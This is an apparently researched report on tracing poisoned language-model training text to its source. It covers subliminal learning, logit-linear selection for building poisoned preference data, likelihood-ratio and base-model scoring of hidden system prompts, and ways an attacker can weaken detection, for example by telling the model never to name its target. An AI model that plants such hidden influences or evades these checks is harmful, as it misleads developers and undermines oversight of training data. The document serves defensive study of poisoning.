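# Tracing Poisoned Training Text to Whoever Planted It, With and Without the Attacker's Prompt

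## What it means to trace a poisoned text to its source

Data poisoning is the placing of text in a language model's training corpus, the text it learns from, so that the model acquires a property its developer did not intend. Most of a large model's corpus comes from the web. Developers usually start with web snapshots of billions of pages each, collected by the non-profit Common Crawl, and then clean them (Wollowski, 2025, *Large Language Models*). One cleaned version, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, holds 156 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, after filters removed duplicates, computer code and sentences with words on a blocklist. Later stages of training use smaller sets, typically prompts paired with the responses a developer wants. Other language models now write some of this material (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*).

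Outsiders can reach both kinds of material. Anyone can publish a page that a crawler will later copy, and a company that sells training data can put anything in the files it delivers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on tampered models, describes attacks on web-scale training sets as increasingly practical. These attacks don't necessarily need much text. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents can plant a backdoor (a behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories, DeepSeek's R1 model trained on it, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. The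 source of that text is known without tracing because Pliny co-wrote the published account of it.

Poisoned text is hard to trace when nobody admits to planting it and it looks like the text around it. Such a sample, which may be a single document or a prompt with its response, carries a hidden influence, which is a preference or behaviour that the trained model picks up even though the plain meaning of the text does not express it.

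### How a hidden instruction gets into ordinary text

A language model computes the probability of a text one token at a time. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of the whole text is the product of these steps. In the notation of *Introduction to Large Language Models*, a set of course notes, $P(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$ is the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones, so that

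$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = P(w_1)\,P(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdots P(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1}).$$

If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability of all three together is their product, 0.01. This product becomes tiny for longer texts, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. With natural logarithms, the sum here is about −4.6. The closer a text's sum is to zero, the more probable the text is under the model.

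The probability a model assigns to a text depends on what comes before it. A system prompt is an instruction that the operator of a chat model places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, write $p_\theta(y \mid x, s)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ and system prompt $s$ assigns to a response $y$ when the user's query is $x$. Changing $s$ changes this probability. Sometimes the effect is obvious, as when $s$ demands answers in French. If $s$ tells the model to love owls and $x$ asks for a list of numbers, the effect is a small shift in which numbers come up, which a reader of the list cannot notice. Training data normally contains $x$ and $y$ but not $s$, so tracing means reasoning back from $y$ to $s$, and from $s$ to whoever wrote it.

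In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that such small shifts can carry a preference from one model to another, an effect they named subliminal learning. As Feng and colleagues describe the set-up, a teacher model receives a system prompt such as "You love owls" and then a request to continue a short sequence, such as 192, 437, 362, 144, 711. It replies with more numbers, and the experimenters discard any reply that contains anything else. They then fine-tune (train further) a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the owl prompt, but afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal and brings owls into answers to everyday questions. In poisoning terms, the owl prompt is the generating prompt, the teacher is the generating model, and the preference for owls is the hidden influence.

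Someone tracing a suspicious text may not know which model wrote it, so it matters whether a student must share the teacher's starting model to pick up its preference. In the original experiments this seemed necessary. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Later results show that preferences can pass between different models through numbers, but the effect is usually weak and in some pairs absent. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small open models on each other's number lists and counted the students whose preference ended up above that of every control student. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% did in the Pythia family, with a median rise of 35 percentage points among them, and 86% did in the OLMo family, with a median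 rise of 9.6 points. When the teacher came from one family and the student from the other, 14% did, with a median rise of 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models. A Qwen student trained on the lists of an OLMo teacher that preferred cats named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training.

Preferences seem to pass between different models more easily through ordinary prose. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model told to favour, for example, the United Kingdom answers everyday instructions, and filters remove any answer that refers to the country. The preference can still pass to students built on other models. Follow-up work attributes this to subtle traces of meaning that survive the filters and that human readers and model judges can often detect. Feng and colleagues find this work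 consistent with their own results. If that explanation is right, a poisoned text may contain both quirks of the generating model and faint traces of meaning. The quirks are easiest to detect with that model or a close relative. Many models can detect the traces of meaning, so these are less useful for identifying where the text came from.

### Four questions about one delivery

Suppose a data supplier offers an AI lab 10,000 answers to everyday questions: how to plan a household budget, how to word a complaint, what to check before signing a lease. A chat model wrote them under a system prompt that told it to favour Company A and never to name it. The lab's staff read a few hundred and find them helpful and dull. They can ask four things about the delivery, and each calls for more evidence than the one before:

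1. Are these answers poisoned?
2. What influence do they carry, and whom does it favour?
3. Which prompt and which model produced them?
4. Who planted them?

To call the answers poisoned, the lab needs a sign that somebody made them differ from clean answers, but it does not yet need to know what was planted. This can be difficult because the damage depends on the training as well as the text. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. A student named the cat 3% of the time when they adjusted every weight, and 87% of the time when they trained only the smallest possible add-on to the model. With 10,000 lists, the size of the Company A delivery, only students trained with the smallest add-ons picked up the preference, though prose may behave differently. The answers could therefore still be poisoned even if a lab trains on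 them and sees no change in its model.

To identify the influence, the lab needs to know in which direction a batch of text pushes a model, as well as that the batch is unusual. An unusual batch may only reflect a house style, or a model the lab has not seen before. The influence may also appear only on certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues had a teacher model answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, and trained a student model on the teacher's number lists. The student then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. An investigator who asked the trained model about brands in general would miss a preference for Company A that appeared only when purchasing managers asked.

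Identifying the prompt requires an even closer match, since many prompts can instil the same preference. Hu and colleagues tried to recover the hidden prompt from number lists alone. For one set, the true prompt began with "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." Their method returned a description of an enthusiastic and knowledgeable assistant with a profound love for cats, which identified the right animal but didn't reproduce the wording. That would be enough for many purposes, but not for a lab that wanted to compare the wording with a file on the supplier's server.

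The last question can't be answered from the text alone. A prompt that fits the answers perfectly is evidence of the instruction the model received, but who gave that instruction has to be established from access records, payments or testimony. An upload log may show who slipped the answers into the delivery before anyone has worked out what those answers do to a model. The answers to the four questions are best treated as separate findings, and a claim to have "traced" a text is hard to judge without knowing which of them it covers.

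### Whom attribution is supposed to find

Researchers usually call tracing "attribution", and they use the word for several of these findings. *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning governance by Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021), defines it as "the process used to identify principals responsible for model failures". Principals here are the parties with a role in a system: end users, the model's owner and builder, the data collector, adversaries and a trusted arbitrator. One party can hold several roles, such as a supplier that both collects the data and poisons it. The survey compares attribution to malware analysis, where investigators try to establish whether a state was behind a program, and treats detection as a step that has to come first.

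By that definition, attribution should identify a party, but the techniques they list for data poisoning find the poisoned data, by spotting outliers or looking for odd patterns in a model's internal activations and gradients. Similarly, *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that identifies texts. It serves question-answering programs that look up documents before replying. When such a program names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI, the system finds the documents that caused the error. This helps whoever has to clean the database, but it doesn't show who planted the documents. Investigators get closer to a party in federated learning, where many participants each train on their own data and send in updates. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) cites several studies that try to pick out the malicious participants, though investigators must still connect a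 participant with a person or organisation.

The fourth question requires a narrower meaning of "principal", which is the person, organisation or AI system responsible for planting the text. The beneficiary is the party the hidden influence favours. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper on models that covertly serve somebody's interests, instead uses "principal" for the actor whose interests the model advances, which this report calls the beneficiary. Whoever planted the text will also be the beneficiary in many attacks, but the definitions have to allow for attacks in which they are different parties.

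In the delivery to the lab, the beneficiary is Company A. The principal might be Company A's marketing department, an employee of the supplier who owns shares in Company A, or a competitor who hopes the lab will discover the bias and blame Company A. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) lists possible attackers: an outside actor such as a foreign power, an insider, a misaligned AI system, or some combination of these. If the attacker is an AI system, the model that generated the text could itself be the principal.

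There may also be no principal. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) observe in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that subliminal learning could happen by accident as well as by design. The supplier might, for example, have set up its chat model to write advertisements for Company A and forgotten to remove the instruction. The 10,000 answers could then be word for word the same as in a deliberate attack, and Company A would still benefit. Knowing whom a text favours gives an investigator a place to start, but on its own it is weak evidence of who planted the text.

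### How much the investigator knows beforehand

Which of the four questions the lab can answer depends heavily on what it has at the outset. It is best placed when it has the exact generating prompt and access to the generating model, perhaps because a former employee of the supplier handed over both. Known-attacker attribution means testing whether a text fits a prompt the lab already has. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, treats scoring with the real prompts on the real generating model as a ceiling that measures how much signal there is to find.

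At the next level down, the lab has only a list of suspected prompts, such as "favour Company A", "favour Company B" and no hidden instruction. Amram's main method needs roughly this much information. It uses a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, and a one-paragraph description of each hypothesis. Any such list may omit the true prompt.

At a still lower level of knowledge, the lab knows only the attacker's aim. For example, it may receive a tip that the data favours Company A, but have no hint of the prompt or the model. Forethought discusses contests in which some teams poison models and others try to catch them. It suggests that organisers could let the defenders test for the attackers' specific hidden goal, such as loyalty to President Macron.

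At the lowest level, the lab has only the text. Searching that text for poison or its content is blind detection, though few investigators start entirely blind. The system of Zhang and colleagues, for example, assumes no knowledge of the attack strategy, but it starts with a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported, and the wrong answer shows a good deal about the attacker's aim.

The term "blind" is clear only if we specify what the investigator doesn't know. An investigator may not know the text's aim, its source (the party behind it) or the model that wrote it, and can lack one of these while knowing the others. In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues give their method no hint that an animal is involved, but they run it on the same model that generated the lists. Amram's tests across model families use a different model from the one that wrote the text, but the aim isn't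 fully hidden. A Qwen base model can partly detect signals in text that an OLMo model generated, provided that somebody supplies the candidate aims.

| Case | Aim | Generating model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, number lists | Unknown | Known | Not examined |
| Amram, base model from another family | Candidates supplied | Not needed | Not examined |
| The lab on the day of the offer | Unknown | Unknown | Supplier known, principal unknown |

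The lab has the supplier's name on a contract, which neither study required, but unlike the researchers, it doesn't know the aim of the poisoning or which model wrote the answers. It can ask the supplier which model was used and with what instructions, but it then has to decide whether to believe the reply.

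## Scoring a text against the attacker's known prompt

Suppose a former employee of the supplier gives the lab the system prompt behind the 10,000 answers and the name of the chat model that wrote them. Anyone can download that model's weights, so the lab can measure how much more probable the leaked prompt makes each answer.

### The ratio and how to compute it

Take a query $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and call the leaked prompt $s$. The model assigns the response a probability $p(y \mid x, s)$ with the prompt in place and $p(y \mid x)$ without it. Dividing the probability with the prompt by the probability without it gives the likelihood ratio. Its logarithm is the log-likelihood ratio, which splits into a sum over tokens because the probability of a text is a product:

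$$\Lambda(y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x, s)}{p(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\log p(y_t \mid x, s, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means all the tokens before $y_t$. To compute the sum, the lab runs the model over the finished answer twice, once with the prompt and once without, and records the probability of each token in the answer. The lab doesn't have to train a model or generate new text, but it does need the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to a chat model don't always disclose.

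A response of three tokens is enough to show the arithmetic:

| Token | Probability with the prompt | Probability without it | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.182 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.223 |
| Whole response | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.405 |

The prompt makes this response 1.5 times as probable, and the log ratio is 0.405. The middle token adds nothing to the log ratio because the prompt leaves its probability unchanged. If the lab initially put the chance that the model had the prompt at 50%, it should now raise that to 60%. One text seldom provides strong evidence, so investigators usually pool many texts.

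If the prompted model wrote the responses, the average of $\Lambda$ over many of them approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is never negative. The average is zero or below if the unprompted model wrote them. Hu and colleagues measured the average negative log-probability of number lists from a Qwen model prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. It was 0.410 with the generating prompt and 0.523 with an empty one, a gap of 0.113.

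The lab also has to decide what "without the prompt" means. Many chat models insert a default system message when the operator writes none. With Qwen's default message, the average was 0.516, which narrows the gap slightly to 0.106. An honest supplier would probably have given its model some instruction too, such as to be brief and polite. In that case, the lab should compare the leaked prompt with that instruction instead of with no prompt.

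### Why no other test is more powerful

A test is any rule for deciding which texts to flag. It can go wrong by flagging innocent texts or by missing poisoned ones. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which applies when each of two hypotheses gives a definite probability to every possible text. The lab first sets a limit on the share of innocent texts it is willing to flag by mistake. Of all the rules that stay within this limit, the one that flags a text whenever its likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold catches the largest share of the texts that came from the prompt.

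Suppose the lab limits the total probability of flagging a text written by an innocent model. Each text it adds to its list of texts to flag uses up part of that limit, equal to the probability that an innocent model writes the text. Adding the text also raises the chance of catching the prompted model, by the probability that the prompted model writes it. The lab does best by adding the texts with the highest ratio of the second probability to the first, which is the likelihood ratio. A careful reader or a classifier trained on thousands of examples can match this rule but can't beat it.

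The lemma applies only if the lab has the true prompt, the true model and a fully specified alternative. If someone filtered out some of the responses, $p(y \mid x, s)$ is still the probability that the model wrote $y$, but no longer the probability that $y$ ended up in the dataset. Amram notes this exception when applying the lemma.

The size of the error is easy to work out when the same filter has gone over both kinds of text. Let $k_s(x)$ be the share of the prompted model's responses to $x$ that survive the filter, and $k_0(x)$ the share of the unprompted model's responses that do. For a response that survived, the correct log ratio is

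$$\Lambda(y) + \log k_0(x) - \log k_s(x).$$

In Amram's experiments, a chat model wrote 1,200 answers under a prompt to love owls and 1,200 with no hidden prompt. Amram then removed every answer that mentioned animals or looked suspicious, which left 536 answers from the owl prompt and 1,032 from no prompt. The uncorrected ratio therefore understates the evidence for the owl prompt by roughly $\log(1032/536)$, or 0.66 per answer, which is more than the total score of the three-token example. For a prompt that gave the model a secret wish to harm the user, 1,035 answers remained after filtering, so the correction is almost zero.

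The error can be worse if only the attacker filtered. An innocent answer that mentions owls may score very high under the owl prompt, even though it can't have come from the attacker, whose filter would have deleted it. Hu and colleagues also assume in their mathematics that nobody filtered the responses and that the model sampled at temperature 1, drawing each token with exactly the probability it had computed. An attacker who chose a lower temperature would have got the most likely tokens more often, and the lab would have to know the temperature to correct for this.

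### Averaging over tokens, and whether the score tracks influence

The log-likelihood ratio is a sum, so long texts tend to have larger values than short ones. Shah, Chooi and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Influence Between Language Models*, use the mean per token instead, in a score they call MDCL:

$$\text{MDCL}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\,\Lambda(y)$$

For the three-token response, the mean is 0.405 divided by 3, or 0.135. The mean makes texts of different lengths easier to compare, but it is not the statistic in the lemma. A 100-token response with a mean of 0.05 has a sum of 5, so the prompt makes it about 148 times as probable. That response is far stronger evidence that the prompt was in place than the three-token response, yet it ranks lower by the mean. The sum is therefore better for deciding where a text came from, while the mean is a reasonable way to find texts in which the influence is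 concentrated.

Shah and colleagues tested whether the score is related to what a student model learns. They took number lists from teachers with a favourite animal, ranked them by score, and trained students on different parts of the ranking. Students trained on the 10,000 highest-scoring lists acquired the preference more strongly than students trained on 10,000 random ones. The 10,000 lowest-scoring lists had almost no effect for most animals, although they came from the same teachers under the same prompts. So the score can separate samples that pass on the preference from those that merely have the same origin, which would help a lab clean a dataset without discarding all of it.

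Shah and colleagues found no such effect when the teacher and student were different models. A high score under one model is therefore a poor predictor of how the text will affect another.

### Scoring pairs of answers

Labs also train on preference data, in which each query comes with two responses and a label for the better one. Training raises the probability of the preferred response $y^+$ relative to the rejected response $y^-$, so what matters is how the prompt changes the balance between them. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, measure this with a score of four terms:

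$$w = \big[\log p(y^+ \mid x, s) - \log p(y^- \mid x, s)\big] - \big[\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

Rearranging the terms gives $w = \Lambda(y^+) - \Lambda(y^-)$, the log-likelihood ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Suppose the preferred response is the three-token text above, with a log ratio of 0.405, and the prompt lowers the probability of the rejected response from 0.020 to 0.018, which gives a log ratio of −0.105. The pair then scores 0.51.

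Aden-Ali and colleagues use the score to build poisoned data, in a procedure they call logit-linear selection. They start from an ordinary preference dataset and write a system prompt for the behaviour they want. A model then scores every pair in the dataset against that prompt. According to Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of slides on the method, the group adjusts the scores for response length, discards pairs with negative scores and keeps a top fraction of the rest. Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture by one of the authors, add that the group also removes examples directly related to the behaviour. The student trains on what is left and never sees the prompt. In one demonstration, the prompt was to answer in Spanish, and the student did so after training even though the dataset contained no Spanish. Other subsets gave students a favourite animal or the persona of an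 evil ruler.

To explain why this works, Aden-Ali and colleagues propose a log-linear model. They suppose that one can represent each system prompt by a list of numbers, $\phi(s)$, and each query with its response by another, $\psi(x, y)$, such that

$$\log p(y \mid x, s) \approx \langle \psi(x, y), \phi(s) \rangle.$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Each list has around 10,000 entries, which is very few compared with the number of possible texts. Subtracting the same expression for the empty prompt, $\phi(\varnothing)$, gives

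$$\Lambda(y) \approx \langle \psi(x, y),\, \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing) \rangle.$$

The difference $\phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$ is the direction in which the prompt pushes the model, and the log-likelihood ratio measures how far a response points that way. Most responses have nothing to do with owls, but nearly all point slightly towards or away from the prompt "You love owls". In a random sample, these small contributions largely cancel. If somebody keeps only the pairs that point towards owls, the contributions add up, so 10,000 pairs that score 0.01 each total 100. On this account, training on such pairs moves the student's default behaviour in the same direction, and it ends up acting as if it had the prompt.

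The explanation assumes that the representations of queries and responses stay nearly fixed during training and that different models have roughly the same ones, as Syla and Li spell out. The evidence on whether models share them is mixed. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports in its abstract that the effect of a selected subset persists across models with different architectures, but Amram reads the paper's results as showing only weak transfer between model families. The Stanford slides end with the question of whether the log-linear model or something else explains these effects. The score doesn't depend on the answer, since it uses only the probabilities that a model computes.

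Feng and colleagues tested the four-term score on response pairs from a model that wrote the preferred response under an owl prompt and the rejected one without it. Training on the highest-scoring pairs transferred the preference more strongly than training on a random set of the same size, much as Shah and colleagues had found for number lists. Feng and colleagues also applied logit-linear selection to existing datasets, where the result again depended on how they trained. Students barely acquired the preference from the selected pairs when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak, and raising the penalty strengthened it.

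### A test with the real prompts

Amram measured how well the ratio works when the investigator knows everything the lemma requires except a correction for filtering. Amram generated text with Olmo 3 Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, under one hidden prompt at a time. Some prompts told the model to love owls, eagles or trains. Others gave it a secret desire to harm the user or to become the user's closest friend, but said it had no opportunity to act on that desire and so should act helpful, harmless and honest. For comparison, Amram also ran the model with no hidden prompt. In each condition, the model answered 300 everyday moral dilemmas four times each, in two or three sentences, and continued 1,000 number lists.

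The dilemmas included what to do when a cashier hands over too much change. Word filters removed answers with telltale terms, and a second copy of the model, acting as judge, removed answers that seemed harmful or out of character for an ordinary assistant. The remaining answers look innocuous. For example, when asked about a group member who had done very little work, the model prompted to wish harm recommended a private talk and a fair solution that reflected everyone's effort. Amram also gave this model questions that made it easy to cause harm, and it gave harmful replies 5.8% of the time, the same rate as with no hidden prompt.

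Amram then had the generating model score the texts under the real prompts. The results below are AUCs, the chance that a text from the condition named first scores above a text from the other, for a single text:

| Conditions compared | One answer in prose | One number list |
|---|---|---|
| Love of owls / no hidden prompt | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Love of owls / love of trains | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Love of owls / love of eagles | 0.82 | 0.82 |
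| Secret harm / no hidden prompt | 0.97 | – |
| Secret harm / secret friendship | 0.86 | – |

A few bland sentences were thus nearly enough to tell a model with a hidden intention to harm from the same model without one. Similar prompts are harder to tell apart from a single text, as the figures for owls and eagles show. Amram overcame this by adding up the log-probabilities of ten answers under each of six candidate prompts and choosing the prompt with the highest total, which identified every hidden intention.

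The scores were also close to true odds. Amram fitted a curve to test whether a score converts directly into a probability, like the 60% in the three-token example. A slope of 1 would mean that the conversion is exact, a lower slope that the score overstates the evidence, and a higher slope that it understates it. The eight comparisons in the table gave slopes between 0.89 and 1.41, so the scores slightly overstated the evidence in some cases and understated it in others. A lab with the real prompt and the real model could therefore use the score to measure how strong its evidence is, as well as to rank texts.

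This performance depends on having the prompt's correct wording. When Amram scored the owl and train texts with paraphrased prompts, the AUC for a single text fell by 0.09 to 0.28, though with 30 texts it was still at least 0.98. A lab with a slightly garbled copy of the prompt would need more text but could still get an answer.

Having the wrong model hurt detection much more. Amram gave the exact prompts to Qwen2.5 Instruct, a chat model from another family, and used it to score the Olmo answers. Even with 30 answers at a time, it told secret harm from no hidden prompt with an AUC of only 0.61. When Olmo scored Qwen's answers, the AUC was 0.73. Both figures are uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so 0.61 is barely distinguishable from guessing. Amram suspects that assistant training makes different families assign very different probabilities to the same text, and base models from another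 family did do better. If the former employee had named the wrong chat model, the lab might score all 10,000 answers, find nothing and wrongly conclude that the prompt was a fake.

### Fit with a prompt is not authorship

A text can score high even if nobody ran a model under the prompt to produce it. Feng and colleagues used logit-linear selection to search sources including Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, for pairs that fit the prompt "You really love owls". People wrote the Stack Exchange answers to help other people, without any owl prompt. The selected pairs still score high because some texts in any large collection happen to lean towards a given prompt, and the method looks for those texts.

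In such an attack, the principal poisons the dataset only by choosing which texts go into it. There is no generating model, and the people who wrote the answers had nothing to do with the attack, so an investigator who went after whoever wrote the highest-scoring texts would accuse the wrong people. Because innocently written texts can score high, a search of an untouched dataset would also turn up suspicious-looking texts. The lab would learn more by comparing a delivery with the collection it came from. If the public collection contains pairs that lean both ways and nearly all the delivered pairs lean towards Company A, somebody or some process has probably selected them, though the lab can't tell from the scores who did it.

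Text from a model can fit a prompt that the model never had. Amram scored the owl-loving model's answers under a prompt about having an unspecified hidden intention, which the owl prompt doesn't mention. The generating model still gave these answers higher scores than answers written with no hidden prompt, with an AUC of 0.86 for one answer and 1.00 for ten. Amram attributes this to the prompt being so general that it mostly picks up the presence of some system prompt. Hu and colleagues found a clearer mismatch when they used search programs to look for strings that fit their number lists. One program produced gibberish that the teacher had never been given, yet this string lowered the average negative log-probability from 0.523 to 0.452, well over half the improvement from the true prompt.

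A model's text can also fit a prompt that the model was not given. Amram trained student models on the answers of the model with the secret wish to harm, then questioned them with no hidden prompt. Scoring with a base model still separated these students' answers from those of comparison students, with an AUC of 0.94 for 30 answers. If the supplier's chat model acquired its preference for Company A in training, its answers might fit the leaked prompt even though the supplier's server held no such instruction.

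A low score doesn't prove that a text was written without the attacker's prompt either. The AUC of 0.86 for secret harm against secret friendship means that in about one pair in seven, the friendly model's answer fit the harm prompt better than the harmful model's. Shah and colleagues' lowest-scoring lists likewise came from teachers that had the prompt.

A high score shows that the leaked prompt explains the text better than one particular alternative. If that alternative is no prompt at all, many other instructions that push the model in a similar direction would also score high. A forgotten advertising instruction could be one of them, so if the supplier offers that explanation, the lab would have to score the answers under both prompts and compare the scores.

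## Choosing among several suspected prompts

Suppose instead that nobody leaks the prompt. The lab's staff have heard rumours that two competing firms, Company A and Company B, pay for favourable training data. That gives them three possible explanations for the 10,000 answers: a prompt to favour Company A, a prompt to favour Company B, or no hidden instruction. They don't know the wording of either prompt or which model wrote the answers.

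Amram's main method uses a short description of the suspected assistant in place of the real prompt, and a base model that anyone can download in place of the generating model.

### From a description to a score

A base model continues documents, so Amram gives it the start of one. The document opens by introducing a series of dialogues between various people and an AI assistant. It then has a paragraph describing the assistant, a user's question, and a label showing that the assistant's reply follows. In the lab's case, the paragraph might describe an assistant that wants people to choose Company A and steers its advice that way without naming the firm. The base model then computes the probability that the supplier's answer comes next, counting only the answer's tokens.

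The lab repeats this with the description of the Company B assistant. Write $p(x \mid A, q)$ for the probability of an answer $x$ after the opening with description A and question $q$, and $p(x \mid B, q)$ for its probability after the opening with description B. The score of the answer is

$$\Lambda_{AB}(x) = \log \frac{p(x \mid A, q)}{p(x \mid B, q)}.$$

This has the same form as the log-likelihood ratio for a known prompt, but the probabilities come from a stand-in, so the Neyman–Pearson lemma no longer guarantees that the test is the best available. But the lab doesn't need labelled examples or any training.

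For the dilemma about the group member who had done very little work, Amram compared a description of an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user with one of an assistant that secretly wants to be the user's closest friend. The answer from the model with the harm prompt scored 0.7, which at face value makes it twice as probable under the harm description. The answer from the model with the friendship prompt scored −1.4, which at face value makes it four times as probable under the friendship description.

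Most single answers are less helpful than these two. Over all the answers, the AUC for this pair of prompts was 0.58 for one answer, so Amram adds up the scores of $k$ answers:

$$\Lambda_{AB}^{(k)} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Lambda_{AB}(x_i)$$

Each group of answers covers $k$ different questions, and both generators answer the same ones, so a difference in topic can't produce the result. Amram also tried scoring each answer with the document's other answers placed before it, but scoring each answer alone and adding the scores worked better. The sums tend to exaggerate the evidence. A lab can use them to rank its suspects, but would have to correct them before quoting odds.

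### Compared with simply asking a model

It would be easier to show the answers to a good chat model and ask which prompt produced them. Amram used this as the baseline. The chat model saw both system prompts in full with one question and answer, and had to reply with the letter of the assistant responsible. Amram ran each case with the prompts in both orders, to cancel any preference for a letter, and added up the scores over several answers as before. One of these prompted classifiers was the same Olmo chat model that had written the answers, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The base model had only the descriptions. With 30 samples, the AUCs were:

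| Prompts compared | Material | Base model | The two prompted classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls / trains | Number lists | 0.96 | 0.61 and 0.68 |
| Owls / eagles | Number lists | 0.84 | 0.77 and 0.76 |
| Owls / no hidden prompt | Number lists | 0.70 | 0.02 and 0.21 |
| Secret harm / secret friendship | Number lists | 0.52 | 0.33 and 0.45 |
| Owls / trains | Prose | 0.96 | 0.85 and 0.87 |
| Owls / eagles | Prose | 0.82 | 0.69 and 0.53 |
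| Secret harm / no hidden prompt | Prose | 0.94 | 0.36 and 0.48 |
| Secret harm / secret friendship | Prose | 0.88 | 0.64 at best |

In prose, the base model's advantage over the better classifier is largest for the secret intention to harm, which is also the case closest to a real attack. The model that wrote those answers did worse than guessing when asked to recognise them. Scoring with the real prompts separated the same answers almost perfectly, so the model's probabilities contain information that asking it a question doesn't reveal.

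Reversing the classifier's verdicts would turn an AUC of 0.02 into 0.98, but the lab could only know to reverse them if it already had answers of known origin. Prompted classifiers do succeed where the difference is visible. Given 30 answers, the Olmo classifier perfectly distinguished owl-loving prose from prose written with no hidden prompt, because 56% of the owl-loving answers used the word "I", against 4% of the others. GPT-4.1 performed at chance even on this task. Amram didn't try the much stronger chat models of late 2026, so the comparison may understate how well prompted classifiers can work today.

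On number lists, the base model could not tell the two secret intentions apart (AUC 0.52), although it easily told owls from trains. Both secret prompts tell the model to act helpfully because it has no opportunity to do anything else, and the rest of the prompt apparently leaves little trace in a list of numbers.

Another failure matters more to the lab, because the supplier's prompt told the model never to name Company A. Amram tested a similar instruction by adding a line to the animal prompts telling the model not to mention its animal, and changed the descriptions to match. The models followed the instruction, and the word filter then removed 2% of the owl model's answers instead of 48%. The base model could no longer separate owls from eagles in prose, and its AUC at 30 answers fell to 0.56 ± 0.09. The generating model still separated them well, so some trace of the animal remained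 in the text. Amram suspects that the base model had been relying on words or style associated with each bird, but can't confirm it because the prompt and the description changed together.

Results for more distant subjects held up better in prose, where owls against trains still scored 0.80. On number lists, however, owls against eagles still scored 0.70, while owls against trains dropped from 0.96 to 0.60. An attacker can thus remove much of what this method detects by adding one sentence to the prompt. Two firms in the same trade are probably more like owls and eagles than owls and trains.

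### Six suspects, and one that had to be left out

Amram also ran the six-way test with descriptions in place of the real prompts, again choosing the one with the highest total log-probability. The six options were no hidden prompt, secret harm, secret friendship, a secret love of owls, an open love of owls and an open love of trains. The base model chose correctly 50% of the time from ten answers and 56% from thirty, compared with 17% for guessing. Repeating the test with only Qwen models gave 62% and 70%. The prompted classifiers scored at chance because they chose "no hidden prompt" for most answers, with GPT-4.1 choosing it for 91%.

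These rates are useful for narrowing a list but far too low to justify an accusation. Amram suggests first screening many hypotheses, then comparing the most likely ones in pairs.

The list could not include a description of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Practically any text from a chat model reads like the work of such an assistant, so the base model gives that description the highest probability whatever prompt was used. If the lab lists the innocent explanation, "The supplier told its model to be polite and helpful", the base model will rank it first even when the answers are poisoned. Amram's description for "no hidden prompt" is bland enough to avoid this problem, since it covers only an assistant that reads each message and writes a reply.

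If one description scores well on every text, the lab can measure that advantage by averaging the description's scores over other questions, then subtract the average. This correction raised the base model's accuracy with thirty answers to 62%. To apply it, the lab would need answers from comparable sources, including some it trusts to be clean.

Accuracy can depend even on the grammar of the descriptions. Amram rewrote them as self-introductions, so that the assistant opened the dialogue by saying it loved owls. Most pairwise results changed little, but accuracy with six suspects fell to 34% at thirty answers. An introduction like that makes the base model more likely to mention owls, so it gives a low probability to answers that don't, which were the only ones left after filtering.

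### When the base model comes from another family

In the tests so far, the generating model was built from the same base model used for scoring. The lab can't ensure this match because it doesn't know which model generated the answers. When Amram scored the Olmo answers with Qwen's base model, the AUC for distinguishing secret harm from no hidden prompt was 0.82 at 30 answers, with an uncertainty of 0.07. Olmo's own base model had reached 0.94, while Qwen's chat model reached only 0.61 even with the exact prompts. Olmo's base model did about as well on Qwen's answers as Qwen's own base model did.

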